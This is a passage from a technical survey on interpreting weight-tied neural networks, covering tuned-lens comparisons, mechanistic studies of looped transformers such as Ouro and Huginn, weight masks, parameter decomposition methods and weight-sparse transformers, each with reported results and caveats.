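The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for the different coordinates that layers may use. It learns a linear map and a constant shift for each layer, applies them to the activation, and then uses the output matrix as before. Lopardo and colleagues measured how far its predictions were from the model's final ones, using a divergence in bits that is zero when the two agree. At the input, the divergence was larger for the tied OLMo-1B than for the untied one, at about 9.2 bits compared with 7.0, although it might be expected to be smaller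 in tied models because their activations start out as rows of the output matrix. The gap narrowed gradually in later layers.

Lopardo and colleagues read this as a sign that the first layers of tied models contribute less, though they acknowledge that later layers may make up for any disadvantage. The gap is already present at the input, however, so it may reflect the looked-up vectors more than the layers. The difference in training data also matters more here than in the alignment test, because this comparison is directly between the two models' scores.

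The gaps in the other pairs were larger, at about 17 bits for GPT-Neo against 7 for Pythia, and 25 for the tied Qwen3 model against 12 for the untied one. By the usual formula, a lens that gave each of GPT-Neo's 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 15.6 bits, and for Qwen3's larger vocabulary the limit is about 17. The tuned lenses for both tied models therefore did worse at the input than a uniform guess. This suggests that their training failed there, which makes the OLMo gap more credible, though it is smaller.

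## Looped transformers: the same layers run several times

A looped transformer runs the same group of layers, called the block, several times, which gives it more computation for each weight it stores. The block computes the same function F on every pass, so hₖ₊₁ = F(hₖ), where hₖ is the activations after pass k. One design in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) stores 28 layers. It runs the first 8 once, the next 12 eight times, and the last 8 once, for a total of 112 layer runs.

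Much of the recent research uses two looped language models, Ouro and Huginn, which *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares. The larger version of Ouro has 2.6 billion parameters and runs all 48 of its layers four times. Its training scores the prediction at the end of every pass, so each pass has to end in a state that the output matrix can decode. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and loops only four layers. Two other layers run once before the loop, and two more run once after it. Users choose the number of passes, and each pass mixes in the output of the opening layers, which is known as input injection.

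### Changing one pass or all of them

Overriding an activation during pass 3 tests how that activation affects the rest of the run. Editing the block's weights, however, changes the computation in every pass, as well as the input to every pass after the first.

How much one pass matters also depends on how well its effects survive the later ones. Suppose a single number h follows the rule h → w·h + 1, with w = 0.5 and a starting value of 2. Since 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, h stays at 2. Now raise w to 0.6 on some or all of four passes:

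| Passes with w = 0.6 | Change in h after four passes |
|---|---|
| First only | +0.025 |
| Second only | +0.05 |
| Third only | +0.1 |
| Fourth only | +0.2 |
| Sum of the four | +0.375 |
| All four | +0.435 |

Each later pass halves a change made before it, so the last pass seems to matter eight times as much as the first, although both use the same weight. (The remaining 0.06 is the interaction term, as in the chain worked by hand earlier.) Over many passes, editing every pass moves h to 2.5, while editing only the first has almost no effect. An override also fades, so if someone sets h to 6 after the first pass, it is back down to 2.5 after the fourth.

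Huginn behaves somewhat like this. Wang and Reid found that adding or removing content in its state affected only about the next two passes. But when they replaced the injected input with the input from a prompt that differed by one word, the model switched to the other prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the replacement began as late as pass 12 of 16. Ouro has no input injection, but each of its passes tends to reconstruct the original content, so an intervention has to continue through all the remaining passes. In both models, if patching an activation on one pass fails, that is weak evidence that the activation is unimportant.

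### Passes that advance by different amounts

With tied weights, every pass applies the same function, but different passes may perform different steps of a task. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) studied what each pass does by training small looped models to follow arrows through a graph. The graph has ten nodes, each with one arrow leaving it and one arriving. The input lists the arrows and a starting node, and the model must name the node eight hops away, where a hop means following one arrow. Some models ran a two-layer block eight times and others ran it six times. Training scored only the final answer.

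Wu and colleagues then applied the output layer after each pass to see which node the model would have named. Of the twelve eight-pass models, five moved along the path one node at a time. Two others moved two nodes per pass, reached the answer early and stayed there. One six-pass model moved two nodes on its second and third passes and one node on each of the last three. These results are based on the most common prediction over many test graphs, so they describe a model's progress but not the mechanism behind it.

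To control that progress, the group froze the weights of this last model and put a learned linear map, J, before an extra seventh pass:

h₇ = F(J(h₆))

After six passes the model should have the eight-hop answer. The researchers trained one version of J, the one-hop map, to make the extra pass produce the next node, and another, the two-hop map, to make it produce the node after that. On graphs not used to train either the model or the map, the one-hop map raised accuracy from 48.2% to 99.6%, and the two-hop map reached 98.2%.

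J acts on each token separately, so the block has to carry an arrow's destination from one part of the input to another. In a related test with two extra passes, the answer was the right node in 0.7% of cases when read straight after the second map, and in 78.9% when read after the block had run.

This control was lost when the one-hop map was used repeatedly. Using it on two successive passes reached the right node 93.6% of the time, but by the eighth use accuracy had fallen to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten nodes.

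### Copying where a head looks

An attention head's attention pattern is the set of weights it gives to different positions. The pattern determines which positions the head reads from, and the value vectors determine what it reads there. Wu and colleagues separated the two by patching from one run into another.

Suppose the first run is at node C, and its graph has an arrow from C to D. The second run is at node A, and its graph has arrows from A to B and from C to E. Without patching, the first run should output D and the second should output B. If the second run receives only the head's attention pattern from the first run, it should look up C in its own graph and output E. If it receives the head's whole output from the first run, it should output D.

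The group tried this on three six-pass graph models and on Ouro. For Ouro, they turned the graph into sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob" and asked who had the letter after a given number of steps. They lightly fine-tuned Ouro on questions of up to four steps, then froze it and trained a linear map on questions of up to eight steps. They applied this map before passes 2, 3 and 4. They patched one head in each graph model and sixteen heads on Ouro's fourth pass.

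| Patch | Predicted answer | Graph models | Ouro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern only | E | 77.8% | 71.1% |
| Whole output of the head or heads | D | 80.9% | 93.8% |

They then tested whether the map J works by changing attention patterns. In the graph models, copying patterns from a run with J into a run without it raised one-hop accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, and copying them the other way lowered it from 99.7% to 68.1%. In Ouro, copying the patterns reproduced almost all of the map's effect. The model answered 251 of 256 eight-step questions correctly with the map and none without it. Copying only the sixteen patterns into the run without the map gave 248 correct answers.

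Ouro's patterns from passes 2 and 4 weren't interchangeable, even though the heads and their weights were the same on both passes. When the group put patterns from pass 2 into pass 4, the model got none of the 256 questions right. Copying only the values, using patterns from an unrelated graph, or choosing other heads in the same layers also gave zero. The score without any patch was zero too, so these controls show that the substitutes didn't help, but not whether they did harm. In the experiment with two different graphs, wrong-pass patterns never produced the predicted answer E. The model kept its original answer 137 times out of 256 and usually gave some other wrong name the rest of the time, so the wrong-pass patterns seem to have done some harm as well.

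Swapping patterns between one-hop and two-hop runs of the graph models also changed which node they named. With patterns from the two-hop run, the one-hop run gave the two-hop answer 65.9% of the time, up from 0.1%. The reverse swap raised the rate of one-hop answers in the two-hop run from 0.5% to 78.5%.

These experiments support the claim that the same weights can compute different things depending on the incoming state. In a causal model, F is still a single function that the network uses on every pass. F performs the one-hop step on some inputs and the two-hop step on others, much as one attention head can find the digits in a sum and the names in a sentence.

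### Does the map select an ability or create one?

A map with 25,088 trained numbers might add an ability that the block never had. To check, Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of eight-pass models. Within a pair, both models had the same starting weights and training data. One learned from the final answer only, and the other also learned to name the next node after every pass. The group then trained new maps for an extra pass:

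| Training of the block | One-hop accuracy with a map | Two-hop accuracy with a map |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| A correct node after every pass | 100% | 13.2% |

If the maps supplied the steps themselves, the kind of block they were attached to shouldn't matter much. The earlier six-pass models fit this pattern too. In the three that moved two nodes at a time without any map, using the two-hop map twice succeeded in 85–98% of cases, compared with only 18–23% for the one-hop map used twice.

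This makes selection the much more likely explanation, at least for maps of this kind. It is less certain how common such flexible blocks are. The figures of 99.6% and 98.2% come from a single trained model, and the group chose the three graph models for the attention experiments because those models already took both one-hop and two-hop steps.

### Fixed points and repeated stages

Other research finds that the passes closely repeat one another. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) gave 256 school mathematics problems to four looped models: Huginn, Parcae, the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro, and a Llama model converted to looping after ordinary training. They ran each model for 128 passes and measured how far every layer's state was from its value on the last pass. The states soon stopped changing from one pass to the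 next in Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama, but kept drifting in Ouro.

A state that stops changing is a fixed point, a value h\* for which F(h\*) = h\*. The state still changes from layer to layer within the block. If the block has two layers, B₁ and B₂, and B₂(B₁(h\*)) = h\*, then the state between them is B₁(h\*) on every pass, and the activations cycle between h\* and B₁(h\*). Attention patterns settle as well, because each layer applies the same weights to the same state on every pass.

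At a fixed point, someone who knows what happens on one pass knows both the function and the values of the next. An edit to the shared weights also can't change pass 20 without changing pass 19, because both receive the same input. The same problem arose with the two church domes whose keys were identical.

Blayney and colleagues also compared the stages within each pass. In ordinary transformers, some layers spread their attention over many tokens and others concentrate it on a few, and the last layers mostly refine the next-word prediction. In each pass of Ouro, attention varied from layer to layer as it does across all the layers of an ordinary Llama model. The converted Llama repeated the middle stages of the model it came from. Huginn repeated a cycle that didn't match any ordinary model they knew of.

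When the group ran Ouro for more passes than it was trained on, these stages drifted. To test whether instability was the cause, they trained small versions of Parcae with a fixed number, ρ, that sets how much of the state carries over directly to the next pass, apart from what the layers add. ρ plays roughly the same role as w in the four-pass example. The models were trained on at most 16 passes. With ρ = 0.25, the stages stayed almost the same up to 128 passes, while with ρ = 1 they drifted and the model's predictions got worse. This is better evidence about the cause than the comparison of Ouro with Huginn, because those two models differ in many other ways.

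### A staircase of hops

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models on a similar graph task, with 16 nodes in a cycle and questions of up to 15 hops. They used linear probes to find where in the network each node on the path became readable. In a model that ran a four-layer block eight times, the nodes of an eight-hop path became readable one after another, roughly one per pass, although training had never scored the intermediate nodes. Sesodia and colleagues call this pattern a staircase.

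The number of hops per pass depended on the number of passes. An eight-layer block that ran only four times made several hops per pass. In two of the three training runs examined, a two-layer block that ran 16 times made about one hop per pass, finished by pass 12, and made no further hops.

A node that can be read from the state may still play no part in producing the answer, so the researchers also patched the state. They took a second prompt with the same graph but a different starting node, and copied its state at the answer position into the first prompt's run after a chosen pass. If the model uses this state, it should finish the second prompt's walk. In two of three training runs, copying the state after the second pass or later always produced the second prompt's answer on six-hop questions. In the third, this happened only from the sixth pass onwards.

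The patch shows that the state at the answer position determines which walk the model completes, but not that this state records only the current node. If it did, copying in a state from a prompt with a different graph should make the model continue from that node along the arrows in its own prompt. This happened in only one of five training runs, so the copied state probably also contains information that makes sense only with the original graph.

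Sesodia and colleagues compared the looped model with an ordinary 32-layer transformer, which does the same number of layer computations but has eight times as many parameters. They trained each from scratch five times and counted how many runs learned to answer questions of every length:

| Training of both models | Looped: 4 layers, 8 passes | Untied: 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
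| Learning rate 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The untied model can represent a solution, but it learns one over a narrower range of learning rates. It also solved the task differently, since at the middle rate the intermediate nodes of a four-hop path became readable only in the last few layers. When the group scored predictions at three intermediate layers during training, the untied model learned the task in two of five runs at the highest rate, and it formed a staircase in both.

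The 32-layer model started from its own random weights and was trained separately, so it isn't an untied copy of a looped model. The comparison is therefore about how tying affects learning, and it provides little evidence about how one use of trained weights affects an answer. The looped models also had two advantages apart from tying: an extra learned vector for each pass and a different way of setting some of the starting weights.

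### How repetition and variation fit together

Shared weights make the passes behave alike locally, but a pass's effect on the answer depends on when it runs. Wang and Reid measured this using average derivatives, which describe how a small change in one layer's state alters a later state. When the later state was the same distance ahead on each pass, the derivatives were similar across passes, with a cosine similarity of 0.885 in Ouro and 0.9991 between two passes of Huginn. When the later state was Ouro's final output, two uses of the same layer were no more alike than any two layers (0.676 compared with 0.711).

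The apparent conflict comes partly from what the researchers measured. Blayney and colleagues' stages are based on how widely a layer spreads its attention. A head that attends only to C has the same spread as one that attends only to A, but in Wu and colleagues' example the two lead to different answers. Blayney and colleagues also compared whole attention patterns and found that a layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern on other passes. But they averaged over heads and prompts, which could hide a difference in the few heads that matter for a question.

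The tasks differ too. The clearest evidence for variation comes from small models trained on graph walks, where every intermediate step has a correct answer, and from Ouro after fine-tuning on letter-passing questions. The evidence for fixed points comes from larger models working on school mathematics without such fine-tuning. Sesodia and colleagues don't claim that staircases form in ordinary pretraining, and they note that Lu and colleagues (2025) found little sign of one in Huginn.

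Ouro does show some progress from pass to pass on ordinary language. Wang and Reid gave it a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". On the first pass, they could read only words such as "boots" and "shoe" from its middle layers. "Italy" appeared on the second pass and remained through the last two. On general text, the model's most likely next token after the third pass already matched its final choice 92% of the time. Graph models also stayed at the answer once they had reached it. Passes may differ while the model is still working out an answer and repeat once it has one, which would fit most of these results.

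### Giving each pass some weights of its own

Several designs keep most weights shared but add a few that belong to one pass. Jaggi (2026), in *Tying the Loop*, describes a method called Relaxed Recursive Transformers, which adds a small LoRA adapter for each pass. If W is a shared matrix, pass k uses

W + AₖBₖ,

where Aₖ and Bₖ are narrow matrices that only this pass uses. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 adds 65,536 numbers per pass, about 0.4% of W's size. Changing A₃ or B₃ changes the function on pass 3 and leaves the functions on the other passes alone, so modularity holds for changes that fit into the adapter. Changing W still affects every pass. Knowledge is partly separate as well, since someone who knows the weights of pass 2 needs only the small adapter to know those of pass 3.

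The extra vectors in Sesodia and colleagues' looped models are a simpler case. The models add a learned vector to every token's state before each pass, with a different vector for each pass. Each one is a steering vector that the model stores among its weights. Wu and colleagues' map before the seventh pass is similar, except that they added it after training the block.

Jaggi ties only part of each layer. His models are mixtures of experts, in which many small MLPs, the experts, take the place of a layer's single MLP, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Several consecutive layers share one set of experts. In his preferred design, each of these layers keeps its own router and its own attention weights. An engineer can then edit attention in one layer alone, but an edit to an expert affects every layer in the group whose router chooses it. The separate routers make it possible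 to remove a single use: changing one layer's router so that it never picks a certain expert leaves that expert available to the others. (The router would then pick another expert instead, so this isn't a pure ablation.)

To see which parts need to be separate, Jaggi trained 32-layer models in which he left the first two and last two layers untied and divided the other 28 into two groups. With no sharing, the loss was 3.432. The last column gives how often two layers that share experts chose the same first-choice expert for a token, which would happen about 3% of the time by chance:

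| Separate for each layer | Loss | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither router nor attention | 3.511 | 73% |
| Router | 3.512 | 16% |
| Router and attention | 3.469 | 12% |

Giving each layer its own router made the layers choose very different experts but didn't improve the model. Separate attention weights did improve it. Visible differences between two uses of shared weights therefore don't reliably show whether the differences help. In a larger model, sharing experts among groups of four layers cut the parameters from 7.12 to 3.50 billion and hardly changed the loss (2.825 compared with 2.820).

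An experimenter can change one pass of an existing model, for example by loading altered weights for pass 3 and restoring the originals for pass 4. Ouro has four passes, so 16 runs per prompt would cover every combination of altered and unaltered passes, enough to calculate all the interaction terms. There may be no published study that edits or ablates a looped model's weights on one pass only.

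Wang and Reid ran an experiment on Huginn that amounts to editing weights on only some of the passes. They reduced the injected input from a chosen pass onwards. A linear layer mixes this input into the state, so multiplying the input by 0.25 has the same effect as multiplying the weights applied to it by 0.25. At a quarter of the normal strength or less, the predicted next token changed for all eight prompts, even when the reduction covered only the last four of 16 passes. At three-quarters strength, it stayed the same for at least seven of the eight. Restricting the reduction to a single pass would show how much damage one altered use of the weights can do before later passes repair it.

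## Weight masks and parameter decomposition: intervening on parts of the weights

An experimenter can edit part of a layer by switching off individual weights, or by splitting a weight matrix into simpler matrices and switching off some of those. Both methods use a mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the parts. The weights stay tied if the mask is the same every time the network uses them, and become untied if it varies between uses. Researchers have tried both fixed and varying masks, partly to find out whether a weight that a network applies in many places does the same job in all of them.

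### Removing the weights that one sum needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) describe an early version of the method in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*. They freeze a trained network and give each weight wᵢ a trainable probability of being kept, which starts at 0.9. At each training step, they use these probabilities to draw bᵢ = 0 or 1 for every weight, then run the network on one subtask with bᵢwᵢ in place of wᵢ. A choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so they use the gradient of a smooth approximation. A penalty pushes each probability down unless the subtask needs the weight. The final mask keeps the weights whose probability is above one half, and inverting it removes those weights and keeps the others.

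In the double-addition test, a network receives four two-digit numbers, a, b, c and d, and must output a + b and c + d, dropping any hundreds. Each sum has its own input and output units, but the network could compute both with one adder in the middle. Csordás and colleagues tested a feedforward network, which passes its input once through a series of layers, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that applies the same weights at every time step.

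The feedforward network couldn't use one adder for both sums in a single run, so it received each pair in a separate run. One version of the LSTM saw both pairs together for several steps, and could in principle have added them in turn. Another received one pair after the other. Before masking, all the networks got both sums right. The table gives their accuracy without the weights that the first sum needs, averaged over ten training runs:

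| Network | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, one pair after the other | 4% | 96% |

The second sum's accuracy is more informative than the first's. Removing the weights was bound to make the first sum less accurate, because they include connections to its own inputs and outputs. But if the LSTM had used one adder for both sums, removing it would have made the second sum inaccurate too. Sharing parameters over time therefore didn't make the network use the same mechanism for two identical tasks.

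This is possible because tying over time makes each entry of a matrix equal to itself at the next step, but doesn't tie it to any other entry. Suppose a recurrent network's state is two numbers, and each step multiplies it by

[2, 0; 0, 2].

If one task uses the first number and another uses the second, both tasks double a number at every step. Setting the top left entry to 0 ruins the first task at every step but doesn't affect the second, because the network has learned the same operation twice and stored it in two places.

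Csordás and colleagues also trained networks to add or multiply, using the same input and output units for both. Here the two tasks shared more weights near the inputs and outputs than in the middle. They conclude that sharing depends more on where a task's inputs and outputs are than on what the task computes.

They caution that inverting a mask is useful only when two tasks use entirely separate weights. Redundancy could also make the test misleading. If the LSTM had two copies of a shared adder, the mask might remove one while the network computed the second sum with the other. But they also compared the masks for the two sums directly and found little overlap. If each mask had picked one of two copies at random, the masks would have overlapped more often.

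### Writing the weights as a sum

A single weight may be too small a unit, or the wrong one. Consider the matrix

[3, 1; 1, 3] = 2·(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + (1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ.

Every entry of the matrix on the left combines parts of both terms on the right. For the input (1, 1), the second term contributes nothing, so an experimenter can remove it without changing the output, but removing any single entry of the matrix would change it. Parameter decomposition looks for terms like these, called components, in a trained network.

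*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). APD trains a set of components, each as large as the whole network, with three objectives. First, the components must add up to the original weights. Second, each input should need as few components as possible. To train for this, APD estimates every component's effect from gradients, keeps the most important ones, and trains those to reproduce the original network's output. Third, each component should be simple, which means having low rank and occupying few layers.

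One of their test networks squeezes five features into two numbers and then restores them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W has five columns, one per feature, and the natural component for a feature is a copy of W in which all the other columns are zero. APD found components whose directions closely matched the true columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but they were about 11% too short. Because the network compresses with W and restores with Wᵀ, removing a component affects both steps. APD therefore selects a component for both steps together, just as an edit to a tied embedding matrix affects both of the matrix's uses.

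In another test, a network computed 100 functions with only 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, but some components also computed part of another function. The method required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings to use on anything beyond such toy networks.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it cheaper by writing each matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

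W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ

A small auxiliary network predicts each subcomponent's importance for the current input, as a number g from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, which leaves a subcomponent with g = 1 intact and can shrink one with g = 0 by any amount. The subcomponents and the auxiliary network are trained together to reproduce the original output despite this scaling, with a penalty that keeps g low.

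Removing unimportant parts by random amounts helps to expose false decompositions. Suppose a weight of 1 is written as 1 + 5 − 5, with the last two terms marked as unimportant. A test that always removed both terms together would accept this decomposition because the weight stays at 1, but removing only one changes the weight to −4 or 6. The new method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks it was tested on, including some that APD could hardly decompose.

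### From toy networks to a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extends that method to a small language model. The new version is called VPD, for "adVersarial Parameter Decomposition". Besides drawing random masks, VPD uses gradients to search for the permitted masks that do the most damage, and trains the subcomponents to withstand them. It also penalises subcomponents that are needed too often, to discourage any one of them from combining several jobs.

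The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were in use. An average token position needed 205 of those in use, or 2.1%. The model uses the same embedding matrix to read and predict tokens, but the researchers didn't decompose it, so the results don't show whether the two tasks rely on the same parts of the matrix.

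The next table gives the model's average prediction error on new text, and the share of the original training computation that would have been enough to reach the same error:

| Version of the model | Loss | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

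The third column shows that the last version has lost much of what the model gained in training, although its loss is close to the original's. In the harder adversarial test, the divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging masks and 25.3 after 160 steps. The claim that unimportant subcomponents can be removed in any combination therefore holds only against a fairly brief search. Bushnaq and colleagues add that complete robustness may not be desirable.

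### Masks that differ by token position

APD and its immediate successor select components for each input. Their toy networks process a single vector at a time, so they have no token positions to distinguish. VPD computes a separate mask for each token position. If m is the mask value for subcomponent c at position t, the layer there uses the matrix

Wₜ′ = m₍ₜ,₁₎U₁V₁ᵀ + … + m₍ₜ,C₎U_CV_Cᵀ.

The original model applies the same matrix W at every position, but the masked model may apply a different matrix at each one. The masked model therefore behaves like a copy of the original whose weights have been untied across positions and then edited.

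A tied edit uses the same edited matrix everywhere, so it can't always reproduce the effect of editing each use separately. With the matrix [3, 1; 1, 3], keeping only the first component at one use turns (1, 0) into (2, 2), and keeping only the second at another use turns (2, 0) into (2, −2). No single matrix can do both, because a matrix that turns (1, 0) into (2, 2) must turn (2, 0) into (4, 4).

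Like any untied edit, switching off a subcomponent at one position can also be done as an activation intervention, by subtracting

(1 − m)·U_c(V_cᵀxₜ)

from the layer's output there, where xₜ is the layer's input.

VPD still respects the tying in one way, because the subcomponents are the same at every position and only the masks vary. A subcomponent that the model doesn't need at one position may be essential at the next, so it can't be deleted from the saved model. If each position used a random 2.1% of the 10,000 subcomponents, a text of 100 tokens would use about 87% of them. The real share is probably lower, since some subcomponents are needed at almost every token, but it must still be well above 2.1%.

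Position-specific masks also make the adversarial test stricter than a test of ordinary weight edits. They can remove a subcomponent at one token and keep it at the next, which no edit to the shared weights can do. A decomposition might fail the adversarial test because of such masks and still correctly predict the effect of removing a subcomponent at every position.

### Princesses and brackets

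Bushnaq and colleagues used these masks to find circuits whose nodes are subcomponents at particular positions, a finer division than whole attention heads or MLP blocks. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A circuit with 150 nodes kept this prediction fairly intact under the adversarial test, giving "her" a probability of 0.443.

Without the adversarial requirement, the researchers could shrink the circuit to six nodes. With everything else switched off, it predicted "her" with a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's. But when an adversarial search partly restored the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six nodes were enough to produce the answer, but they didn't explain how the intact model produces it, which also depends on parts that suppress other predictions.

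Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects any mask found without adversarial testing, which would include the masks in the double-addition test. The inverted masks are less vulnerable to it, because the model must still compute the second sum correctly with nearly all the remaining weights switched on.

In a second example, the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". The researchers removed the subcomponents of layer 1's attention output that the circuit uses at "v", apparently only at that position, and the probability fell to 0.015. If the removal was limited to that position, this is an untied weight edit in a language model, since the same matrix stayed intact at the other tokens.

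They also removed two MLP subcomponents. Removing the one in layer 3 lowered the probability of ">" by 0.389, and removing the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.304. These losses add up to 0.693, more than the starting probability of 0.547. Removing both lowered the probability by 0.501, so the interaction term is +0.192. Separate weights can therefore interact much as two uses of one weight do.

### Changing what a subcomponent writes

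The same decomposition can guide an ordinary edit to the tied weights. A subcomponent UVᵀ reads its input along V and writes along U. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that responds mainly to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept V and replaced U with a vector that favours the token "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

This is a rank-one edit, like those that change a fact in a language model. Its effect at each position is proportional to Vᵀx, so it has unintended effects wherever an ordinary colon produces an input with a component along V. Unlike fact editing, which computes its direction from examples of the subject, this edit takes its direction from a part that VPD had already found in the model.

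For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters to do the same thing. An adapter trained on ten examples caused less disturbance near the emoticons than the manual edit, but more in general text. One trained on 947 examples caused less disturbance than the manual edit in both places. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, so other edits may not work as well.

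Even subcomponents don't always have a single function. For example, one subcomponent that helps carry the information that a princess is female is also active in other contexts, including scientific texts.

### Training most of the weights to be zero

Another approach is to train a model whose individual weights are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every update. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This sparsity leaves each neuron with few connections, so it can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

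The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. They fixed every node outside the circuit to its average activation at all token positions. Like ablating a unit everywhere in an image generator, this is equivalent to a weight edit, so the weights stay tied across positions. At equal task performance, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well.

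In the string-closing circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts a matching mark. The circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between these parts and the rest of the network. Some of the other 32 may serve other tasks. Gao and colleagues checked nodes on general code and found that some, but not all, had the same single meaning.

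Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. A channel in layer 2 detects opening brackets at every position, and an attention head averages this signal over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to leave out the outer closing bracket. The unpruned model made this mistake. The prediction came from knowing that the same weights do the same job at every token, so its success is better evidence for this explanation than the circuit's size alone.

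Sparse models of this kind are inefficient to train and run, and making them sparser worsens their predictions. The group found it hard to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable.

### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether one description of a single weight can hold for all of a model's text. They set an MLP weight to zero at every position and recorded where the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python rules to describe those positions, for example "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

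To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule holds, and then everywhere except where it doesn't. Both versions apply the weight at some positions but not at others, so they are untied edits. If L₀ is the model's normal loss and L₁ is its loss with the weight removed everywhere, the two scores are

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight kept where the rule holds − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

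inverse = 1 − (loss with the weight kept where the rule fails − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀).

Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Keeping it only where the rule holds gives 2.001, so recovery is 0.9. Keeping it only where the rule fails gives 2.008, so inverse is 0.2. A rule passes if recovery is at least 0.75, inverse is at most 0.25, and it holds at no more than half of all positions. This rule meets the first two conditions.

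The two scores also show an interaction between positions. If the effects of removing the weight at different positions added up, recovery and inverse would sum to 1. In the example they sum to 1.1, because removing the weight in both places does slightly more harm than the separate removals added together. The examples that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim print have sums between about 0.98 and 1.06, so the interaction between the two groups of positions seems small for those weights.

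They tested the sparse Python model of Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model that a researcher named Drori had trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights with a rule that passed:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
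| Sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report in their abstract that 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description. That range doesn't match any column of the table, and the strictest test supports about 10 to 15%. The comparison between the two story models is the clearest evidence that sparsity helps, because the two models share an architecture and training text.

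### Does a shared weight do one job?

Some individual weights do seem to have their own rule. One weight in the Python model has the "import" rule, with a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. The model applies this weight at every token, but it affects the loss only at "import" and "from". In the same model, a neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, each with its own rule, such as one for two-digit numbers. A neuron that seems to have one function can therefore combine several narrower ones.

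But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that the rules describe when a weight matters, not what it contributes. A short rule can also cover unrelated cases. Some rules list tokens, such as "th", "ode" and "b", and a weight that matters at those three tokens may have three separate functions.

The scoring can also overlook a second effect. In the sparse story model, a weight with a rule for the word "as" has a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. Taken literally, these figures mean that the weight improves predictions at "as" and makes them slightly worse elsewhere. The harm elsewhere raises the score instead of lowering it. (Recovery above 1 can also be noise when a weight's total effect is very small.)

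A weight without a passing rule may still have only one function. One weight in the string-closing circuit matters inside open strings. Its best rule scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, far below the pass mark of 0.75, but 0.83 when they could also use the previous eight tokens. Changing which language model wrote the rules shifted the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the sparse models always did better than the dense ones.

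Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that most parameters in sparse models have an explanation if one counts the zeros. In a model where 99% of weights are zero, about ten of every 1,000 weights are nonzero, and only one or two of those would have a reliable rule. Nearly all of the explained weights are therefore zeros, which do nothing.

In a 2026 post, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori raised the further objection that a small, readable circuit may not be how the full model does the task. The six-node circuit for "her" shows that this can happen, though in a dense model. Gao and colleagues have a partial answer. Deleting their circuits' few nodes from an otherwise intact model badly damaged its performance on the tasks, which shows that the nodes are necessary, but other parts of the model could still contribute to its answer.
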